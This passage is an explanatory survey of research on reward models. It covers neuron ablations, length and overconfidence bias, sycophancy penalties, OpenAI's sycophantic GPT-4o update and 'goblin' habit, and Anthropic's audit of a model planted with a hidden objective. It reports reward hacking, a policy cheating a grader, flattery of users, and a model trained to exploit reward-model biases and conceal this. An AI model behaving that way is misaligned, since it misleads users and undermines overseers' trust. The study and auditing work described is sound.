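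### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

The same conflict can arise inside a reward model that has only one score. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, two researchers trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. They started from three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each starting model separately on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both together, using three random seeds in each case.

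The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for each objective, where a neuron is one of the numbers computed inside an MLP. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the data for that objective, set them to zero and measured accuracy again. The results below, in per cent, are for the part of RewardBench taken from XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process.

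| Trained on | Refusal preferred for dangerous requests | Same, neurons at zero | Answer preferred for safe requests | Same, neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 71.2 | 5.8 | 32.8 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 70.1 |
| Both | 86.1 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 61.0 |

Before any neurons were removed, the harmlessness models preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness models almost always preferred an answer. Removing the harmlessness neurons lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy by 22 to 30 points on the six safety tests where refusing is right and raised it by about 25 and 27 points on the two where answering is right. Average accuracy across the eight tests fell by about 12 points.

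The researchers conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the opposite one, but damage to the network would produce much the same results. Every figure in the table moved towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two answers, as did almost all the others on RewardBench's two-answer tests. The scores themselves also clustered closer to zero. If the harmlessness neurons had been suppressing a working ability to judge helpfulness, removing them could have pushed accuracy on the safe requests above 50%, but it rose only to 32.8%. Removing random neurons generally did less damage, so the selected ones matter, but that doesn't show what they represent.

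Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers removed the neurons. One of the harmlessness models, built on SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, had an accuracy of 49% when they set the neurons to zero and 22% when they set each neuron to its average value. The researchers preferred zeros because the averages gave much more variable results.

### Shared neurons

The helpfulness and harmlessness models have many of these neurons in common. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either, and got about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer gave 30%. But the paper also says that the shared neurons make up less than 5% of the network, which is inconsistent with a 50% overlap. If each set contains 10% of all neurons, an overlap of 50% requires 6.7% to be shared, and 5% would give an overlap of only 33%,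 barely above chance.

Some of the overlap may come from the selection rule, which picks neurons that are highly active on helpfulness data even if they are just as active on other text. A neuron that is highly active on almost any text would enter both sets, especially since the two models started from the same pretrained network. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between that network's most active neurons on two unrelated kinds of text.

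In the models trained on both objectives, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing neurons specific to one objective. Before the removal, accuracy averaged 61.0% on the harmlessness tests and 50.5% on the helpfulness tests.

| Neurons set to zero | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
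| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The researchers used patching to test whether the shared neurons serve both objectives or set them against each other. They copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model into a mixed model, did the same from a harmlessness model, and compared the effects. A test counted as +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On the harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. Both patches used the same text and network architecture, which avoids the problem of mismatched words in Nadaf's patching.

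That is reasonable evidence of a conflict over when to refuse. On the helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04 and random ones averaged +0.09. This difference is too small to support the wider claim that the two objectives compete for the same neurons throughout. The researchers did not train any policies, so the conflict's effect on a chatbot is unknown.

Larger models may lose less accuracy when trained on both objectives. Among the SmolLM2 models with 135 million parameters, those trained on one objective were about 70% accurate on held-out comparisons for that objective, and those trained on both were 64% accurate on the mixture. With 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were about 74% and 73%. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but the largest of them has less than half as many parameters as the largest SmolLM2 model. Skywork and ArmoRM are nearly five times as large as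 that SmolLM2 model, and nobody has run this experiment at their size.

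## Removing length, overconfidence and other biases from the score

Setting whole groups of neurons to zero damaged the small helpfulness and harmlessness models in many ways, so a developer who wants to correct one bias needs a more selective method. Researchers have worked longest on correcting length bias, because RLHF so often makes answers longer.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters in three settings, each with a different source of preferences: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-made comparisons of chatbot replies (RLCD). To control for length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score in each bin changed after training. The gain at equal length is the average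 of these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

| Setting | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in score | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as the answers from after training. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain from writing more.

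The researchers also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language-model judges preferred these policies' answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time in the three settings. For policies trained on the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse than the length-only policy in all three settings, even though it produced longer answers in two of them.

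Attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. Adding a length penalty to the reward stopped PPO from raising the score at all on WebGPT and Stack. Another attempt balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

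### Five biases in five newer models

*One Bias After Another* covers three Skywork reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on a small network called DeBERTa. The researchers measured five biases:

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong answer to a maths problem with a short correct one, then with a padded version of the correct one | Padding changed accuracy by 7 to 34 points |
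| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points |
| Position | Move the correct answer between options A and D | Accuracy varied by up to 28 points (standard deviation) |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model had judged correctly | The model sided with the user 24–63% of the time |
| Style | Correlate the score with how typical an answer is of one language model compared with others | Average correlation about 0.1, at most 0.37 |

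Some reward models favour longer answers, but others now favour shorter ones. DeBERTa preferred the correct answer 50% of the time when it was short and 84% when it was padded. The other four models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and the Allen Institute's model fell from 81% to 56%. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

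The style measure is how much more probability one language model assigns to an answer than a panel of other models does. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Training on these scores could push a policy towards Qwen's phrasing, although answers in that style may simply be better.

### Taking a direction out of the activations

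The repair needs no retraining. For overconfidence, it works like this:

1. Compute a direction $p$ for the hedging phrase from answers with and without it, as Nadaf did for properties such as confidence.
2. For each new answer, remove the part of its activations $h$ that lies along $p$, which gives $h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$.
3. Compute the score from $h'$.

For a reward model with a single reward direction $w$, the new score is

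$$r' = w \cdot h' + b = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h + b.$$

The repair therefore amounts to replacing $w$ with a vector perpendicular to $p$. This is similar to editing a feature's weight in SARM, but less precise. To remove several biases, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular to one another.

Subtracting the reward direction's component along $p$ removes only the bias if $p$ contains nothing else. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, correctness and length, and the reward direction $w$ is (2, 1). If the examples differ only in length, $p$ is (0, 1), and the new reward direction is (2, 0). If the longer examples also tend to be more correct, $p$ might be (0.6, 0.8). Then $w \cdot p$ is 2, and the new reward direction is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

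| Answer | Activations | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, correct | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Long, wrong | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Long, correct | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | −0.4 |

Removing a direction that captures only length from the score solves the problem. If the direction overlaps with correctness, removing it takes away more than half the reward for correctness and turns the preference for length into a penalty, so a long correct answer scores lower than a short wrong one. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing short and padded versions of correct answers, which differ in length but not in correctness.

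### Which biases came out

Removing the length bias mostly worked. Accuracy on padded answers rose from 56% to 76% for the Allen Institute's model and from 71% to 81% for the larger Skywork model, which is built on Qwen. For DeBERTa it fell from 84% to 47%, but this counts as a success because DeBERTa's accuracy on short answers had been no better than chance, and only its bias toward longer answers had made it seem accurate. Accuracy barely changed for the Skywork model built on Llama, the one from the automated bias search.

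After the repair, the average penalty for hedging dropped from about 23 points to nearly zero. This also weakened the penalty where it was useful, because a correct answer should usually be direct. On maths questions that the Llama-based Skywork model judged correctly, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one. After the repair it did so only 60% of the time. On questions it judged incorrectly, the figure was 51%, so the repaired score still penalised hedging slightly more often on questions the model judged correctly.

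A related test is closer to the overlap in the example. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. Removing only half of each component left the Llama-based model at 0.35. The right strength of removal evidently differs between reward models, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

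The repair reduced position bias in some models but not in others. Sycophancy was hard to remove without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions. On one set of reasoning tasks, the repair cut the larger Qwen-based model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57% to 17%. This isn't surprising, because the examples contrasted agreeing with disagreeing, regardless of who was right. A linear classifier also mostly failed to separate the two kinds of agreement, which suggests that the final activations contain no simple direction for agreeing wrongly.

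They also class style as resistant, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the same kind of test, removing one direction made style almost undetectable in most of the models, much as it did with length.

### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when all the repairs were applied together. The researchers call this non-inferior, but their margin allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the difference between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The largest loss from a single repair was 2.3 points, for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already close to chance.

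Accuracy can stay the same when the size of the scores changes. For the larger Qwen-based model, removing the position directions left accuracy at 85% but shrank the average lead of good answers over bad ones from 10.7 to 6.9 points. If every lead shrinks in that proportion, the optimal policy changes as if the drift penalty β had been raised by about half. A policy trained on the repaired score could then look less biased only because it has learned less overall.

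The length repair also worked differently outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models already tended to give longer answers higher scores. The repair slightly increased the correlation between length and score in all four, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 in the Allen Institute's model. Longer answers may deserve higher scores on that benchmark. Still, a developer who used the repair to remove a penalty on long maths solutions would have slightly strengthened the tendency to reward length elsewhere.

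No one trained a policy on the repaired scores. The nearest test was best-of-64 sampling. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain coming from DeBERTa. On general requests, a judge that corrects for length preferred the repaired model's picks for four of the five reward models (win rates of 51–54%), but not for the Allen Institute's model (46%). For this test, the researchers built the length direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt without holding quality constant, so the direction may have partly reflected quality.

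### Subtracting a sycophancy probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried to distinguish harmful agreement from ordinary agreement. A probe trained only on questions of opinion learned to flag any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. So they added questions with right answers, in which a reply counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. With two further sets of written answers, the training data came to about 400 examples. At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

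They then subtracted the probe's output $S$ from the reward:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S.$$

They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt. This penalty lowers the score of answers that look sycophantic, whereas removing a direction aims to make the score independent of sycophancy. Because $S$ has no lower limit, an answer can keep gaining reward by looking less sycophantic. A policy trained hard on this reward might learn to disagree for no reason.

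Papadatos and Freedman tested the correction on feedback about poems. They compared how often a comment was more positive than a neutral one when the user claimed to like the poem and when the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the two rates measures sycophancy. They used UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments increased, the gap widened under the ordinary reward and narrowed under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the correction narrowed it further.

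This result is better than the one for sycophancy in *One Bias After Another*, but the test was easier because one of the four training sets, like the test, consisted of feedback on poems. The researchers measured only sycophancy, so the comments chosen using the corrected reward may have been worse in other respects. They also did no reinforcement learning.

### Policies trained on a corrected score

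The main objection to all these repairs is that a policy may respond to the corrected score by moving towards another property that nobody corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, makes this case, pointing out that properties tend to occur together in a policy's answers, so changing the reward for one affects the others.

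A small calculation shows how. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations, and suppose the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve in both, with correlation ρ. If the score adds $a$ points per unit of length and $c$ per unit of confidence, then at β = 1 the optimal policy's averages move by

$$\text{length: } a + \rho c, \qquad \text{confidence: } \rho a + c.$$

Let $a$ and $c$ both be 1, and let ρ be −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging. Both averages then rise by 0.5. Setting $a$ to 0 removes the reward for length. Length then falls by 0.5 instead of rising, as intended, but confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had been holding confidence down. If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting policy, removing the reward for length would not affect confidence.

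The outcome thus depends on the policy and cannot be determined from a fixed test set alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for the same reward model, repair and test set. The repair improves the first policy without side effects, improves the second with a side effect, gives the third a harmful new bias, and only lowers the quality of the fourth. Every measure computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to measure several properties of the trained policies' own answers. None of the 30 bias-correction papers the team surveyed reported enough to do this.

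The team also trained a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters on the scores of the Llama-based Skywork model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. They used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. As the penalty increased, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%, and stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and lower accuracy.

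It is less clear how the length penalty did this. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may be less accurate simply because the policy has less room to work towards a fact. Shortening answers another way and testing accuracy again would help to separate these explanations. The reward model was also an odd choice for a length penalty, since it already scored padded maths answers too low. A fixed penalty per token is also a much cruder correction than removing a direction from the activations, which has not yet been tested in a training run.

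Correcting more biases at once might leave a policy fewer others to exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes editing neurons associated with five biases. Correcting all five gave the best balance between two chatbot benchmarks after alignment, although it came first on only one of three measures. Those benchmarks measure overall quality, so they might not reveal a new bias.

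In another experiment, retraining the reward model did not solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) recorded the tricks a policy had learned during training, paired preferred answers with answers to the same prompts that used those tricks, and trained a new reward model on the pairs. The next policy exploited the new model too, mostly in different ways. This is the most direct evidence for the objection, though it comes from a single retrained model. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing edits to reward models apply a fixed correction to a bias named in advance. Such a correction is of little use against a trick that appears only during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead looks for new tricks while the policy is learning and penalises each one it finds.

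## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o and the goblin metaphors

Developers may not notice a policy's new behaviours until after its release, as has happened twice with ChatGPT. In April 2025 users complained that it flattered them excessively, and about a year later they noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced both habits to reward signals.

The evidence on sycophancy and the goblin metaphors comes from a product that hundreds of millions of people use, which is rare in studies of reward models. But both explanations come from OpenAI itself. It examined scores and outputs, and reports no study of a reward model's activations. It also doesn't say whether each "reward signal" came from a trained reward model, a language model with grading instructions, or something else.

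### An update withdrawn within days

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

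OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

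The company has not published the signals, their weights or the rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, r_i.$$

As an illustration, suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the rating signal adds 1.5. If 20% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives these results:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on ratings | Effect of flattery on the score | Flattering answers after training |
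|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 47% |

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined score still penalises flattery, but flattery is about 40 times as common as it is without the ratings. The penalty can therefore become too weak to prevent a bad habit long before the score starts to favour it.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Changes that each leave flattery penalized can still reward it when combined. For example, if the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and two changes each add 0.3, flattery still loses 0.2 points with either change alone but gains 0.1 with both.

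Other accounts also point to user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. They report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

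Still, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no training run with the rating signal removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the late March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. If the rating signal was new in April, it can't explain the March version's behaviour.

### A weight on hearts

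Researchers at Meta published the kind of measurement that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a message from Meta's chatbot with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. They then tested each version on live users.

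| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, although the user hadn't ended the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave one when they finish chatting. Han and colleagues use this count to explain the habit, not to predict it, but anyone who had counted the word before training the policy could have seen the incentive.

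Meta used each reward on its own set of prompts, so this doesn't test a single summed score. But the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which makes the cause much clearer than in OpenAI's case.

### Tests that shared the bias

OpenAI had tested the April update before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, people liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

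Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. People who give flattery a thumbs-up are likely to prefer a flattering version in a trial too. Meta's results show the same problem: a developer who chose between the three versions by counting hearts would have picked the least helpful one. An independent test for sycophancy might have shown whether the model was sycophantic, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

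Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to that process. It committed to blocking a release over personality or honesty problems even if the A/B results look good, and to giving hands-on testers more influence. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. All of these are checks on the finished policy. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to change the reward to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

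### Where the goblins were

The goblin metaphors appeared more gradually. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

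With GPT-5.4 the numbers rose further, and OpenAI noticed a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, Nerdy, asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other personalities and the default therefore shared 33.3% of the mentions among 97.5% of the responses. The ratio of the two rates is

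$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78,$$

so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other.

This alone doesn't show that the reward was a cause. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some odd metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

### The audit of the reward signals

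To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

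That percentage counts datasets, not answers, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score difference. Getting 76.2% takes at least 21 datasets, with higher scores in 16 of them. A fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. That would be good evidence that a signal was at fault if OpenAI had suspected it beforehand, but it is weaker evidence if OpenAI picked out the signal because it looked unusual.

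The answers were not counterfactual pairs either. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself affected the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

OpenAI's comparison is cruder, but it may better predict what a policy will learn, because training reinforces whole answers. When a property is rare, the comparison needs many samples. This ruled it out for the search of Skywork's reward model, but a company that has just finished a training run already has many samples.

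### From Nerdy to everything else

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This would be expected if training multiplied the word's probability by the same factor whatever the prompt. The rates themselves were still very different. For example, if the Nerdy rate doubled from 1 answer in 100 to 2 in 100, and the rate without the prompt was 78 times lower, the latter would have risen from about 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 3,900.

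OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is plausible, but the company reports no control run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates.

Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers that earlier models wrote, which can spread a habit further. If those answers mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them by imitation, even if no reward favours them any longer. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

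OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. By the figures above, that should have removed about two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The company also dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and creature words became more common again in that model, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) reports that users noticed the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

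As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people found the instruction and discussed it so much that OpenAI felt it had to explain. OpenAI's explanation includes no measurements from a model trained without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the best test of the diagnosis.

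### Testing the spread in small models

The goblins prompted an independent experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt in every example, and then counted how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and 51% with others. When they trained a model with a prompt for a playful mentor, the gap between that prompt and others was 62 percentage points, so the habit stayed largely confined to the training prompt.

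Across 15 prompts and four habits, a habit generally spread further when the training prompt produced activations close to those the model had without any system prompt. The correlation between the distance separating these activations and how confined the habit was to its training prompt was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

The result for the playful mentor doesn't fit well with OpenAI's account, in which rewarding a distinctive personality also changed ordinary answers. The training method may explain the difference, because these models learned about goblins by imitation. In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen model on programming problems, with one system prompt throughout and a grader the model could cheat. Qwen then cheated on 42–55% of problems under each of the four prompts the team tried, including one that forbade cheating.

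Zhao and colleagues also found that they could limit the spread of a habit to other prompts by penalising changes in the answers that the model gives without a system prompt. For the Llama model, the penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6% while leaving them at 64% under the training prompt. In the programming experiment, it reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. A developer could try the same penalty when training a personality, though nobody has reported testing it on a model of ChatGPT's size.

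### Would an earlier check have caught them?

A check of the reward before training finds only problems that someone already suspects or that a search turns up. Sycophancy was an obvious problem to check for, because researchers had studied it for years and OpenAI had already listed it as a behaviour to avoid. The company could have scored flattering and candid answers to the same prompts under the old and new weights, then checked whether the difference between their scores had changed. This would probably have revealed the problem if the check used the combined reward, since each part of the update had looked fine separately. It might still have missed effects of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI thinks made sycophancy worse in some cases.

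Nobody had a reason to suspect that training rewarded goblin metaphors. An automated search like the one on Skywork's model might have proposed creature metaphors, but it would probably have discarded them, because it keeps only properties that a judge dislikes and even OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or charming. The problem was how often goblins appeared across many conversations, which a judge can't see when comparing two answers to one prompt. The difference in score may also have been small. By the formula for the optimal policy, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common if it adds about β to the score of every answer that contains it, which is 0.2 points when β = 0.2.

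In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) show that a search can find some faults that nobody has named. They used sparse autoencoder features to compare the chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and predicted how DPO training on it would change a Llama model. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions closely matched the actual changes (R² = 0.9). The search revealed, for example, that some of the data taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on safety.

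Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. A reward that applies only with the Nerdy prompt is closer to this harder case. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a model to mention goblins by altering 5% of the training data. The model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of prompts, and the team's repairs made this much less common. But the team already knew what to look for, so the experiment didn't test whether they could have found the habit on their own.

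Counting words during training would not require a developer to suspect a particular word in advance. The developer could compare how often each word appears in the policy's answers from one checkpoint to the next, then run OpenAI's audit on the words whose frequency is rising fastest. Many of these would be false alarms, because training also changes a model's vocabulary for good reasons, but someone would have had to examine "goblin" before the model reached any users.

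## A model trained to exploit what reward models like

Counting words can show that a policy has picked up a habit, but not what the policy learned in the process. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies that amplify a reward model's preference for agreement. Such a policy may have learned only to agree, or it may have learned something more general, such as to do whatever reward models tend to like. The two kinds of policy would behave alike on the training prompts but could behave very differently elsewhere.

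Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that the company's researchers deliberately trained to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They call this tendency reward model sycophancy, or RM-sycophancy. The researchers invented the reward model biases and planted the objective, so their experiment can show how such a model behaves and whether auditors can discover its objective, but not whether ordinary RLHF ever produces such a model.

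### Fifty-two invented biases

The training had three stages. First, the researchers continued the model's pretraining on synthetic documents, texts written by a language model. These described 52 supposed biases of the reward models used in RLHF and referred to a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models like answers that add chocolate to recipes, put a country's population in brackets, write whole numbers with a decimal point, recommend films or encourage people to vote.

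In the second stage, the researchers used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit most of these biases in its answers. They held out five biases, so training never rewarded the corresponding behaviours. In the third stage, they trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

The model also exploited the five held-out biases, which are the main test of what it learned. If it had learned a separate habit for each rewarded bias, the second stage should have left the other five behaviours about as common as before.

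Someone who inspected the reward could have correctly listed every behaviour it encouraged and still missed the other five, because the reward contained no incentive for them. Information about those five came from the documents, which described what else reward models supposedly like. An RM-sycophantic policy acts on its beliefs about reward models, and those beliefs can be false of the reward model used to train it.

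The test can't fully distinguish a model that tries to score well with reward models from one that imitates the flawed assistants described in its training documents, because both would exploit the held-out biases. If a document described a bias but said that assistants had stopped exploiting it, only the first model would exploit it.

Real models could in principle pick up similar beliefs. Papers on real biases, such as those towards length and flattery, are on the public web, so pretraining data probably include some of them. This experiment didn't test whether a model would connect such papers with its own training without being rewarded for dozens of the biases they describe.

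### The auditing game

Anthropic then asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts through an API and did not find it.

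The winning teams had two advantages, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. Sparse autoencoders can link an answer to training texts that activate the same features. But according to a summary by the United Nations University, semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, sometimes led to similar findings without any interpretability.

Either way, the auditors had unusually good evidence to find, because the training data described the biases in plain English. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on those documents, so it could have learned features for the biases. When a policy learns a bias from a real reward model, its training data usually contain many examples of the bias but no description of it.

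Auditors could also get the model to reveal its objective by asking it to write something other than an assistant's answer. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples contained information about the reward model biases. When it continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did. Although these rates are low, 20 samples of the second kind have about a 91% chance of including at least one that contains such information.

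### The same training on an open model

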